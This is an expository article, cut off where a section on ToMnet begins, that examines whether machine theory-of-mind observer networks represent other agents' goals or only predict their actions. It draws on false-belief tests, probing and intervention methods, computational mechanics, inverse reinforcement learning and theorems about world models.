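# Machine theory of mind networks: do they represent others' goals or only predict their actions?

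## Predicting actions and representing goals: the question and its terms

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as goals and beliefs, to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Machine theory of mind is the attempt to give this ability to computer programs, and much of that work trains neural networks to predict what people or other programs will do next. Some of these networks predict well, but researchers disagree about whether that means a network contains anything that stands for the other party's goals.

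An everyday example illustrates most of the problem. An onlooker sees a woman leave her house each morning, turn left at the corner and go into a café. The onlooker can predict tomorrow's walk from a regularity (she goes left at the corner) or from a guess about what she wants and knows (she wants coffee and knows where the café is). Both give the same prediction on any ordinary morning. If the café moves to the right of the corner, the regularity still gives "left". The guess about what she wants and knows gives "right" if she has heard of the move. If she hasn't, it probably gives "left" for one more morning and "right" after that.

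A behavioural rule is a learned regularity that links observable situations to actions, with no separate quantity for what the agent wants or believes. "At the corner, she goes left" is an example. A goal variable, in a network, would be an internal quantity that stands for what the other agent wants and gives correct predictions in new situations when combined with the layout. "She wants coffee" is the everyday equivalent, and it helps predict her route on any street map, while the rule about the corner works on only one. If the café moves, that rule fails, but a better behavioural rule, such as "She walks towards the café's sign", still predicts her route without mentioning a desire. A single unexpected change therefore seldom shows which kind of predictor one is dealing with.

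### Agents, rewards and beliefs

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a pedestrian, a chess program or a figure in a simulated maze. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its reward is a number attached to what happens to it, such as 1 for getting coffee and −0.01 for each step. Its goal is the outcome that the reward makes worth pursuing, in this case getting coffee.

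Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, the paper that introduced the network ToMnet, arrange these pieces in a way that suits the question. They describe a world by its states, the actions available in it and the probabilities of passing from one state to another. Reward is missing from that description because they attach it to the agent, which they write as a bundle of five things:

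A_i = (Ω_i, ω_i, R_i, γ_i, π_i)

R_i is the reward function of agent i, and π_i is its policy. The discount factor γ_i sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The function ω_i turns the true state of the world into what the agent can see of it, and Ω_i is the set of things it could see. Two agents in the same maze may therefore want different objects, see to different distances, or both.

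An agent that sees only part of the state acts under partial observability. It has to rely on a belief, its own estimate of the state, which can be out of date. The woman cannot see round the corner from her front door, so on the morning of the move she acts on the belief that the café is where it was yesterday.

In the experiments of Rabinowitz and colleagues, the observer sees the whole maze and every move, but not the agent's reward function, its policy or any label that identifies the agent. It has only behaviour to go on, and the same behaviour is often consistent with different reward functions. For example, a woman who turns left at a corner might want coffee from the café or a newspaper from the shop next door.

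ToMnet is an observer network, a neural network that predicts an agent's future behaviour from its past behaviour without acting itself. A network that plays a game must also choose its own actions. Opponent modelling means building a model of another player to choose those actions better, and the other player (the co-player) may be a partner or a rival. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates the ability to predict another agent's mental states or behaviour from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. The difference affects what a network's success proves, because an observer is trained on the accuracy of its predictions, while a player may be trained only on the result of the game. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses rock half the time, and the other two moves equally often, should play paper, and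 would gain nothing that round from knowing why the opponent likes rock.

### The Sally-Anne test

Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

This is the best-known false-belief test, which checks whether an observer, here the child watching, expects an agent to act on a false belief instead of on the facts. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave it this form, with dolls, in 1985. The right answer is the basket, where Sally left the marble; a child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is now. The test depends on Sally's belief being false. If she had stayed in the room and seen the marble moved, she would look wherever it was, and a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by pointing at the marble. In the 1985 study, 23 of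 the 27 children without a clinical diagnosis answered correctly. According to Leslie (1994), children understand the scene at about age four.

A wrong answer is evidence that the child doesn't understand false belief, unless the child lost track of the story. A right answer is harder to interpret, because a child could also arrive at the basket by using the rule "people look for things where they last saw them." This rule predicts Sally's action from where she was when the marble went in, which anyone can observe, without referring to her beliefs. The long dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind is largely about whether rules like this can explain their behavior.

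### Same answers and same computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two questions about a model's answers. A person observes actions A and uses a mental procedure f to attribute a mental state M to the agent. A model uses a procedure f′ to get from the same actions to its own answer M′. The first question is whether the model gives the same answer as the person (M = M′), and the second is whether it reaches its answer in the same way (f = f′).

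They use multiplication as a comparison. A lookup table of products gives the same answers as a person who multiplies, and if an engineer adds an entry after every mistake, the table becomes more accurate without ever multiplying. They make the same point with the mirror test, in which a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead counts as recognising itself if it reaches for its own forehead instead of the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself. Such shortcuts may be less obvious in language models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

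Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish three meanings of "the model has theory of mind", each including the one before. The first is that the model's answers match people's. The second is that its computation also matches people's. The third is that this shared computation has the form of a theory, meaning a model of how mental states produce actions, which the reasoner uses in reverse to infer mental states from actions. Hu and colleagues think that most of the positive evidence about language models concerns matching answers, while most of the negative evidence comes from attempts to show that the computation differs. If so, both bodies of evidence could be sound.

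The question for observer networks is whether their predictions pass through a quantity that stands for the other agent's goal. Whether they work the way people do is a broader question and a slight distraction, because how people attribute mental states is itself unsettled. The same paper lists rivals to the theory-like account, including simulation through one's own decision-making and a direct mapping from visible features to mental attributes. If people use visible features, a network could compute exactly as they do without having a variable for the goal. A network could also have such a variable and resemble people in no other way.

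Answers alone can help with that. Many of the mazes that Rabinowitz and colleagues used are 11 by 11 grids containing four objects. Even without walls, there are about 24 billion ways to place one agent and four different objects on separate squares, so a network that predicts well in new mazes cannot be relying on a table of memorised ones. But it need not have a goal variable either, because other rules also carry over to new mazes. One such rule is "It goes to the nearest object." Another is "It heads for the blue object, wherever that is", though this is hard to tell apart from representing a goal.

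### Contained, readable, used

Another approach is to examine a network's activations, the numbers its units take on while it processes an input. People who say that a network "represents" a goal may mean that its activations contain information about the goal, that a simple probe can extract this information, or that the network uses it to make its predictions.

The claim that a network contains information about a goal is the weakest of these. It requires only that the activations depend statistically on the goal, so that knowing them would help someone guess it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, treats this as the least restrictive sense of "representation" and notes that in this sense a person's heart rate represents excitement. An observer network meets this requirement almost automatically. In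 a deterministic network the input fixes the activations, and *Before the Choice* (2026) concludes that they cannot hold knowledge absent from that input. The input here is a record of a person's walks, which already contains information about where she likes to go, so even a layer that only copied the record would contain that information.

To show that the information is readable, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. A researcher might record an observer network's activations while it watches a thousand walkers whose destinations are known, fit the weights on eight hundred of them and test the probe on the rest. If the probe correctly identifies the remaining destinations,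 the activations hold the destination in a form that one simple further step can extract. This is a stronger result than showing that the activations contain the information. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a format that no simple decoder can read.

The probe may have found the destination in activations that the rest of the network ignores. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the researcher trains the network, freezes it and only then trains the probe on its activations, so the network's own task plays no part in training the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count with high accuracy from the vectors that correspond to the objects, but swapping in vectors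 from another input no longer affected the predictions. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped predictions although probes recovered little about the count.

So the three claims are not simply ordered from weakest to strongest. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) argues that a network can use a property only if that property is extractable from its activations, but that an extractable property may go unused. The middle layers of the counting networks do not necessarily contradict this. The count may be there in a form too tangled for the probe to decode, or those vectors may carry intermediate signals from which a later layer works out the count. A linear probe can therefore miss a goal that the network uses and find one that it does not.

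To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers can change an activation and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Just any change in the output is not enough. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite work on zebra finches in which silencing one brain region disrupted singing immediately, while permanent damage to it caused only temporary deficits. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song was poor evidence of what the region does. They recommend stating in advance which operation a component performs, and which quantities should change or stay the same when it is altered. In the example of the woman and the café, this would mean changing "coffee" to "bread" in the observer's activations. If the altered quantity is a goal variable, the observer should now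 predict a route to the bakery, even on street maps that are new to it, while its predictions about other pedestrians stay the same.

Philosophers disagree about whether representation also requires the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's criteria for saying that a network represents a property: its activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and misrepresentation must be possible. The paper leaves out the last criterion. It seems worth keeping for goals, if only because it is testable. If an observer mistakes a newspaper buyer for a coffee drinker, its wrong predictions should be the ones that follow from expecting coffee.

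### The two positions

The argument for goal variables is that they are a compact way to predict behavior. To predict the routes of new people in new streets, an observer needs a variable that differs from person to person, stays fixed for each person as the streets change, and determines a route once the map is given. A destination does this, but a list of turnings cannot, because it would need an entry for every corner. On this view, a network that predicts well across enough layouts has learned a variable that functions as a goal, even if nobody designed it to. The strong version of the argument is that every sufficiently accurate predictor must have such a variable. A more cautious version is that training will usually find one because it is the simplest solution.

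Those who think behavioural rules suffice argue that training corrects only a network's predicted actions. Any mapping from past behaviour and present surroundings to the next action will do, and if the test environments resemble the training ones, the network may need only shallow regularities. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that nothing constrains ToMnet to infer reward functions explicitly. A more philosophical argument is that if a set of rules predicts correctly in every situation, it is unclear what a separate goal would add. The natural answer is that the goal is a matter of internal organisation. A network in which changing a single quantity changes every prediction accordingly works differently from one with a thousand separate rules, even if their outputs are identical.

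Much of the disagreement is therefore about how varied the situations must be before rules fail. Different kinds of evidence address different parts of this question. Mathematical arguments can show what any predictor must contain if it is accurate over a stated range of situations. Trials of observer networks in unfamiliar layouts, including tests borrowed from research on infants and animals, compare answers, and they rule out more rules the further the test departs from training. Comparisons of predictors with built-in goals and predictors that imitate past behaviour test whether goals help, but not whether a network acquires them unprompted. Agents that play with or against others show what good play requires, which may be less than a full account of the other player. Probes test whether a goal can be read from a network's internal activations, and interventions test whether the network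 uses it.

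## What accurate prediction requires, shown mathematically

An observer that makes the best possible predictions must have different internal states after any two histories that call for different predictions. A history is everything the observer has seen so far. The observer computes its prediction from its internal state, so if two such histories left it in the same state, it would make the same prediction for both and be wrong for at least one.

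The observer's predictions are probabilities, so their error can be measured exactly. The usual measure is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to what then happened, measured in nats. If the observer gave an event a probability of 0.82 and it happens, the loss is 0.20 nats. If the observer gave it 0.18, the loss is 1.71 nats. The average loss is lowest when the observer reports the true probabilities, so giving the same prediction after two histories with different true probabilities raises the average loss, as long as both histories occur.

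This requirement is weak because a copy of the record would meet it. The more useful question is how much of the record an observer can discard and still meet it.

### What an observer can forget

A sufficient statistic is a summary of past observations that keeps everything relevant to predicting the future. For a bent coin, the number of heads and the number of tosses are enough, and their order is not needed.

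Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, construct the most compact summary of this kind for any stream of observations. They put two histories in the same class if each possible future, of any length, is as probable after one as after the other. They call each class a causal state, though they define it using only observable sequences. They prove that the causal states predict as well as the complete history does, and that any other summary that predicts equally well may split a causal state into smaller classes but cannot merge two of them, except for histories with probability zero. So no equally good summary needs less memory, and any that needs the same amount is the causal states with different labels.

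The proof covers futures of all lengths, so an observer network that predicts only a few steps ahead can need less information. For example, if two pedestrians walk the same three blocks before their routes split, the difference between them doesn't affect next-step predictions until the fork. A network that rereads the whole record before every prediction can wait until then to distinguish them, but a network that carries forward only a compact summary must keep the distinguishing information in that summary throughout.

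Causal states describe a stream that the observer only watches. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) covers systems that also respond to actions. The standard approach to such systems assumes hidden states and keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state. Littman and colleagues instead keep predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow, and its prediction is the probability of those observations if someone takes those actions. If the predictions for a set of tests determine the predictions for all other tests, they are a sufficient statistic.

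Littman and colleagues give the example of a system that occupies one of five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random. The action "reset" sends it to the rightmost position and produces the signal 1 if it was already there. Every other signal is 0. Right after a reset, the chance that another reset gives a 1 is 1. After one or two floats it is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed number of recent signals is enough to work out this chance, because the last reset may lie further back. A probability for each of the five positions is enough. Two predictions are also enough: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 0 and then a 1 from floating once and resetting. Neither prediction refers to a position. Updating this pair requires a complicated rule, and with the simpler linear rules that the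 paper concentrates on, the example takes five predictions. The paper proves that a linear version never needs more predictions than the smallest hidden-state model has states.

So a list of predictions about observable events can replace a belief about something hidden without making prediction less accurate. In the café example, "if the café were on the right, she would turn right" could replace "she wants coffee".

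### Red or blue

For example, suppose a corridor has a red object at one end and a blue object at the other. Half of the agents that enter it want red and half want blue. Every agent steps towards the object it wants with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. The observer knows all this, but not which kind of agent it is watching.

Red is on the left, and the agent takes one step left. By Bayes' rule the probability that it wants red is now

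P(wants red) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The next step goes left if the agent wants red and follows its goal, or wants blue and strays:

P(next step left) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A second observer assumes instead that half of the agents have a habit of going left and half a habit of going right, and that they follow the habit nine times out of ten. After one left step it also predicts a left step with probability 0.82. Every sequence of steps in this corridor has the same probability under both theories, so the two observers will agree after any number of steps and have the same causal states. No amount of data from this layout can show whether the agents have goals or habits, or which kind of observer a network has become.

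Suppose someone then swaps the objects, so that red is on the right. The goal observer predicts a left step with probability 0.18 (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while the habit observer stays at 0.82. If the agents have goals, the expected log loss is 0.47 nats for the goal observer and 1.44 for the habit observer. The habit observer does worse than one that always gives each direction 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. If the agents have habits, the goal and habit observers' losses are reversed. The swap therefore tests the observer only if the experimenter knows whether the agents have goals or habits.

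With layouts mixed from the start, the goal observer's calculation becomes very simple. A step towards red is nine times as probable from an agent that wants red as from one that wants blue, and a step towards blue is nine times less probable. The steps are independent once the goal is fixed, so the ratios multiply, and their logarithms add up:

ln [P(wants red) / P(wants blue)] = (steps towards red − steps towards blue) × ln 9

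After four steps towards red and one towards blue, the difference is 3, and the odds that the agent wants red are 9³, or 729 to 1. An observer that stores "+3" has the same information as one that stores "wants red with probability 0.9986", since either number can be computed from the other. An observer could equally store a prediction, in the manner of Littman and colleagues. If q is the probability that the next step goes towards red, the probability that the agent wants red is (q − 0.1) / 0.8.

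An accurate observer can't rely on the habit observer's count of left and right steps, because that count treats "it went left when red was on the left" and "it went left when red was on the right" as the same. If red is on the left now, the correct prediction for a left step is 0.82 after one of these histories and 0.18 after the other. If the histories are equally common, an observer that can't distinguish them does best to predict 0.5, and its average log loss is then 0.22 nats higher than necessary. An accurate observer must therefore record steps in relation to the objects. It needn't record them as a belief about a desire, because a tally of those steps gives exactly the same predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that ToMnet's inferences came close to an ideal calculation of this general kind, and researchers have since found belief states in the activations of small transformers,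 but neither result settles whether a tally and a goal variable really differ.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, turns the cost of merging into a general bound. He considers an agent that bets on whether some event will follow. Its regret is its shortfall in success, as a share of what the best bettor achieves. Some pairs of histories call for opposite bets, with the true probability at least γ above one half after one of them and at least γ below after the other. If an agent's memory merges such pairs with frequency q, its average regret on the pairs is at least

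q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

In the corridor, γ is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. An observer that always merges the two histories wins half of its bets, while the best observer wins 82%. The merging observer's regret is 39%, which equals the bound for q = 1.

The argument is weaker for trained networks because of the factor q. If a confusion matters in one episode out of a thousand, the bound on average regret is a thousand times smaller than if it mattered in every episode, and training does little to remove the confusion. The theorem about perfect prediction covers rare situations, but a network trained on a finite sample is never perfect, and its errors can remain in those situations.

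### A wall in the way

The plain tally depends on the fact that, in the corridor, approaching an object is the same as heading for it. With a wall in the way, an agent may have to move away from an object to reach it. Suppose the agent stands in a dead-end passage whose only exit is to the right. Red lies just behind the wall on its left, and blue lies far off to the right. For the next three steps, the shortest route to either object leads right, so an agent of either kind steps right with probability 0.9.

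Before this, the observer saw the agent take one step towards red in the open corridor, so it believed with probability 0.9 that the agent wants red. Three steps to the right out of the passage should leave this belief unchanged, because both kinds of agent would take them. The plain tally counts them as three steps towards blue and falls from +1 to −2, which corresponds to odds of 81 to 1 against red. When the agent is back in the open corridor, it steps towards red with probability 0.82, but the observer with the plain tally predicts 0.11, so its expected loss is 1.83 nats.

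The repair is to weigh each step by how much it distinguishes the goals in the layout where it happened:

ln [P(wants red) / P(wants blue)] = Σ ln [P(step | wants red, layout) / P(step | wants blue, layout)]

Each term is +ln 9 or −ln 9 in the open corridor and 0 in the passage, because both kinds of agent choose each step there with the same probability. The repaired sum is still a function of observable behaviour, and a defender of behavioural rules can fairly call it just a better tally. But to compute the weights in a new layout, the observer has to work out where an agent that wanted red would go and where one that wanted blue would go, so it needs some way to find a route to a given object.

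With only a handful of layouts, a network could avoid finding routes by learning the weights for each layout separately. It could also learn rules that are more general than such a table but fall short of route-finding. For example, it might learn that agents head for gaps in walls, which would predict their actions in many mazes but not in one with a locked door. So the wider the range of layouts over which an observer stays accurate, the less crude its substitute for route-finding can be. The mathematics doesn't show that this substitute must represent the object separately.

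### What behaviour leaves open

The corridor observer had an easy task because it knew the two possible goals and how reliably agents pursue them. Inverse reinforcement learning is the harder problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares it with related problems such as planning, which finds a policy given an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal given an environment and a policy, and the answer is in general not unique.

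Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour whatsoever. Besides this empty answer there are usually many others. In a world with finitely many states, suppose that the agent always takes action a₁, and let P₁ and P_a be the tables of transition probabilities for a₁ and for some other action a. A reward R, written as one number for each state, makes this policy optimal exactly when every entry of

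(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R

is zero or more, for every alternative a. (Here γ is the discount factor, as in the agent's definition earlier, and I is the identity matrix.) In words, the agent must never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. These are linear inequalities, and typically a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. To pick one, Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin, and they penalise large rewards. Both are sensible preferences, but the behaviour itself doesn't supply them.

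Reward shaping gives a family of examples that no behaviour of an optimal agent can distinguish. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved the result in 1999. Take any reward function R and any function Φ that assigns a number to each state s, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state after action a. An agent that maximises R′ has the same optimal policies as one that maximises R. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any path. What the agent receives for entering a state it pays back, with discounting, on leaving, so that only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no choice of action can alter that.

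Suppose the woman who wants coffee has a discount factor of 0.9, and Φ is 0.5 at the corner and zero everywhere else. She receives a bonus of 0.45 for reaching the corner and a penalty of 0.5 for leaving it. If she leaves on the next step, the penalty's discounted value is 0.45, which cancels the bonus. If she stays, she receives a penalty of 0.05 per step, and over an unlimited stay the discounted total is also 0.45. She therefore walks exactly as she would if she only wanted coffee, even though her rewards are different.

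Two agents whose reward functions differ only by a shaping term behave alike in every situation. They therefore belong to the same causal state, and the most compact accurate observer merges them. Training an observer network on behaviour does not push it to distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. This does little to weaken the idea of a goal variable, because "wants red" is not a complete reward function.

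The ambiguity is deeper for real agents, which make mistakes, because an observer has to infer both the reward and the planner, the procedure by which the agent turns its reward into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that any policy fits any reward if the observer can assume any planner. An agent that steps towards red nine times out of ten may want red and slip occasionally, but it may equally want blue and usually choose against it, or want nothing and simply act that way. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one, because degenerate explanations such as perfect perversity or an empty reward are about as simple as any that exist. The observer also needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as what sorts of mistake people make.

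An observer makes the same predictions whichever of these readings it adopts, because "wants red and usually succeeds" and "wants blue and usually fails" give the same probability for every step in every corridor. If a variable in a network tracks red against blue, it can be described either way. This ambiguity undermines the claim that the network has discovered what an agent truly wants, but not the weaker claim that it has a quantity that functions as a goal.

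### Changing the situation to learn more

Many rival explanations are not equivalent in this way, and they predict different actions when the situation changes. If the café moves, for instance, a woman who wants coffee will go to its new location, while one who wants a newspaper will still go to the shop that was next door. Richens and colleagues remark, citing work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, that one must know the optimal policy in several environments to fully determine the reward. Each new environment rules out the rewards that would have led the agent to act differently there.

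Varied layouts can separate a left-hand habit, a preference for the nearest object and a preference for red, because these hypotheses predict different behaviour on some maps. They can't separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour on every map. If a reward may depend on the move from one state to the next, the shaping terms cancel on every map, so adding them doesn't change the predicted behaviour. Likewise, the perverse agent that wants blue walks to red on every map, as an agent that wants red does. Accurate prediction doesn't require telling such hypotheses apart.

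An observer that can influence where the agent goes doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach varied situations. The observer should bring it to the open corridor. If the two goals are equally likely at the start, one step there reduces the uncertainty about the goal from 0.69 nats to 0.33 on average, while a step in the dead-end passage leaves it at 0.69.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, build robots on this principle. Their robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a set of policies that a person with this goal might follow. It keeps a probability for each goal and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action of the person. For any state s and history H it also computes how strongly the goals disagree about the person's next action a:

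M(s, H) = Σ D(π̄ᵢ(a | s, H), π̄ⱼ(a | s, H)), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

Here π̄ᵢ is the average over the policies for goal i, and D is a distance between two probability distributions, such as the total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of actions. In the open corridor the total variation between the red and blue agents' next steps is 0.8, and in the passage it is 0. Ghose and colleagues call states with high disagreement critical decision points. Their robot plans several moves ahead and weighs progress on the task against steering the person into such a state. They tested it in a cooking task, where different recipes share steps, and in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot doesn't always see the person. They report that in both it identified goals earlier and more accurately than the alternatives they compared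 it with. The robot's model included goals from the start, so the work shows that a goal variable is useful to a robot that has one but doesn't show that a network would form one.

*Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to that question, because its observer starts without a list of goals. The observer summarises the other agent's behaviour in a vector and learns to predict the agent's actions from it. A second part of the system learns by trial and error to act on the surroundings. It is rewarded only by how much this vector changes from one step to the next, so it learns to provoke behaviour that the model has not yet taken into account. In one task the agent wants to reach the other half of a room, and the wall between the halves always has its gap at the left end. A passive observer only ever sees one path, but the probing observer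 removes a block to make another gap and sees the agent change its route.

Shu and colleagues trained every system on one fixed task design in each of four domains, then tested its predictions in randomly varied ones. The probing observer predicted actions in the new settings much more accurately than ToMnet did, and also more accurately than versions that probed at random or for other kinds of novelty. ToMnet had only the demonstrations from the training setting, so the comparison measures the value of varied evidence more than any weakness in ToMnet's design. The swap in the corridor would lead one to expect this result. Both projects also depend on cooperative subjects. Shu and colleagues assume that the other agent always reveals its intentions truthfully, and the robot of Ghose and colleagues relies on people not changing their goal midway, but a rival who knows that someone is watching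 may hide its intentions or switch goals.

### Agents that must model their environment

Several theorems seem to go further than the argument about histories. They cover agents that act well, not just observers that predict well, and state that such agents must contain a model of their world. These results follow from earlier work by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, whose good regulator theorem (1970) has the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves much less, only that a certain kind of ideal controller follows a deterministic rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state.

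Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe an environment as a network of variables, each with a probability distribution given its direct causes. An intervention changes one variable from outside, for instance by fixing its value or by swapping two of its values. Regret here is the shortfall in expected reward against the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, then one can reconstruct the causal network of all the variables that influence its reward from its policies in those cases. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

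The same method of proof can be applied to the corridor. Red is on the left, an agent has just taken one step left, and a bettor must predict its next step. A correct bet on "left" pays 1 and a correct bet on "right" pays 2. With probability λ, the objects will change places before the step. The chance of a left step is 0.82 − 0.64λ, and "right" becomes the better bet once this chance falls below two thirds, which happens at λ = 0.24. If the agents were less reliable, so that the chance of a second left step was 0.75, the best bettor would switch at λ = 0.17. We can therefore use the λ at which the bettor switches to work out the probability it must be acting on, even if it never states one. Richens and Everitt apply this method to each variable in turn.

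The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on all the variables in the environment, and the reward function must be known. The agent may know which intervention has taken place, which makes the theorem stronger because it also covers agents that couldn't discover this for themselves. The result holds for almost all environments, excluding finely tuned ones in which some variable makes no difference to the expected reward. Finally, the agent's decision must not influence the environment on which the reward depends. Richens and Everitt expected that this last restriction could be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which suggests that it can. The restriction doesn't matter for a passive observer, since its predictions don't change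 what it watches.

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues replaces robustness to change by competence at many goals. The agent does influence its environment here, which has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state in full. Someone gives it a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its policy determines an estimate of every transition probability P with an error of at most

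√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability P = 0.8, an agent that falls short by at most 10% on goals of up to 101 steps must encode that probability to within 0.06. An agent that falls short by up to 90% on goals of up to 1,001 steps must encode it about as accurately. The proof again uses either-or choices, here between "this transition will happen at most k times in n attempts" and "it will happen more than k times". The value of k at which the agent changes its choice reveals its estimate of P.

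Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that break the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals. They also proved that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

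The theorems establish that a capable agent's policy, taken as a whole, contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues state that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. Two networks that chose the same actions would satisfy the theorems equally, even if their internal organisation differed.

### From environments to other agents

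Neither paper's theorems are about other minds, but another agent can be treated as part of the environment. Whether the conclusions still hold depends on what that agent is like.

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem applies quite well to an observer, since they count prediction tasks among those it covers. Suppose the environment consists of the agent's goal, the layout, and the agent's steps, which depend on both. An observer that stays accurate under every intervention on these variables must encode how a step depends on the goal and the layout together. This is close to what defenders of goal variables want to show, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the interventions include switching the agent's goal and that the observer must predict well when told of the switch. Experiments that vary only the mazes don't require this. The theorem also assumes that the goal is one of the variables,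 so if the agents act from habit, the model recovered from a robust observer will contain habits.

Richens and Everitt touch on an argument in the other direction. Many methods for discovering causal structure assume that each variable's mechanism is independent of the others, which they note amounts to assuming that no agents are involved. An agent is something that would act differently if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed. To describe the woman by a mechanism that stays the same when the café moves, a model has to include what makes her take different turns, which means her goal and what she has heard. On this argument, goals belong in the model because they stay constant while the turns vary. The argument applies only to observers that face many kinds of change.

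The 2025 theorem transfers less well. If a co-player follows a fixed policy that depends only on what everyone can see, its moves are part of the transition probabilities. A competent player must then encode how the co-player moves, but only as a set of probabilities for each state, which is a behavioural rule. If the co-player has a goal that the player can't see, the environment is no longer fully observed, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what the agent would then have to learn. If the co-player also learns, the transition probabilities drift, which violates another assumption. *MetaMind* (2026), which proposes a world model for settings with several agents, attributes the failure of existing world models in those settings to the same features (adaptive behaviour, differing goals and partial observation). It concludes that reliable prediction there requires inferring hidden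 goals and beliefs. The corridor suggests a more modest conclusion, that prediction requires the distinctions a belief about goals would draw, in whatever form.

Nayebi's results fill part of the gap, because they allow for hidden states and for agents that are good only on average. He doesn't discuss co-players, but his bound on merged histories applies to them if a co-player's goal is treated as one component of the hidden state and its behaviour is a fixed function of that state. If a player bets well on a co-player's moves across situations in which the goal matters, its memory can't merge histories that point to different goals. One of his corollaries concerns tasks with several hidden regimes. If each regime is read as a different co-player goal, the player's memory must distinguish between goals wherever the difference reverses a confident bet.

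Nayebi also proves that such bets can reveal little. Suppose that someone bets at even stakes on whether an agent's next step will go towards red. The best policy is to follow the sign of the tally, whether agents follow their goals 90% of the time or 70%, so the bets don't show which rate the bettor assumes. Only bets against a range of fixed odds recover the probability. Even then, Nayebi notes, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states that its tasks never test. A perfect player can therefore ignore a co-player's goal if it never changes which bet is best.

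## ToMnet, an observer trained only on behaviour

Theorems about accurate predictors don't show what a network learns from a finite record of behaviour. ToMnet is a good test case for this question because Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it to predict what agents do and, in all but the last of their experiments, gave it no information about what an agent wants or believes. They built it at DeepMind in 2018 from fairly small convolutional and recurrent networks. The agents it observes move through mazes of 121 squares. Researchers have borrowed from its design for several later observer networks or used it as the baseline.

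### The network and its training

In each training example, ToMnet receives records of a few past episodes in which an unlabelled agent moved through mazes. It then receives a new maze, sometimes with the agent's first steps there, and predicts what the agent will do next. Memorising individuals helps little because the next example uses a different agent. The network has to learn how to form expectations about an unfamiliar agent from a few episodes, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

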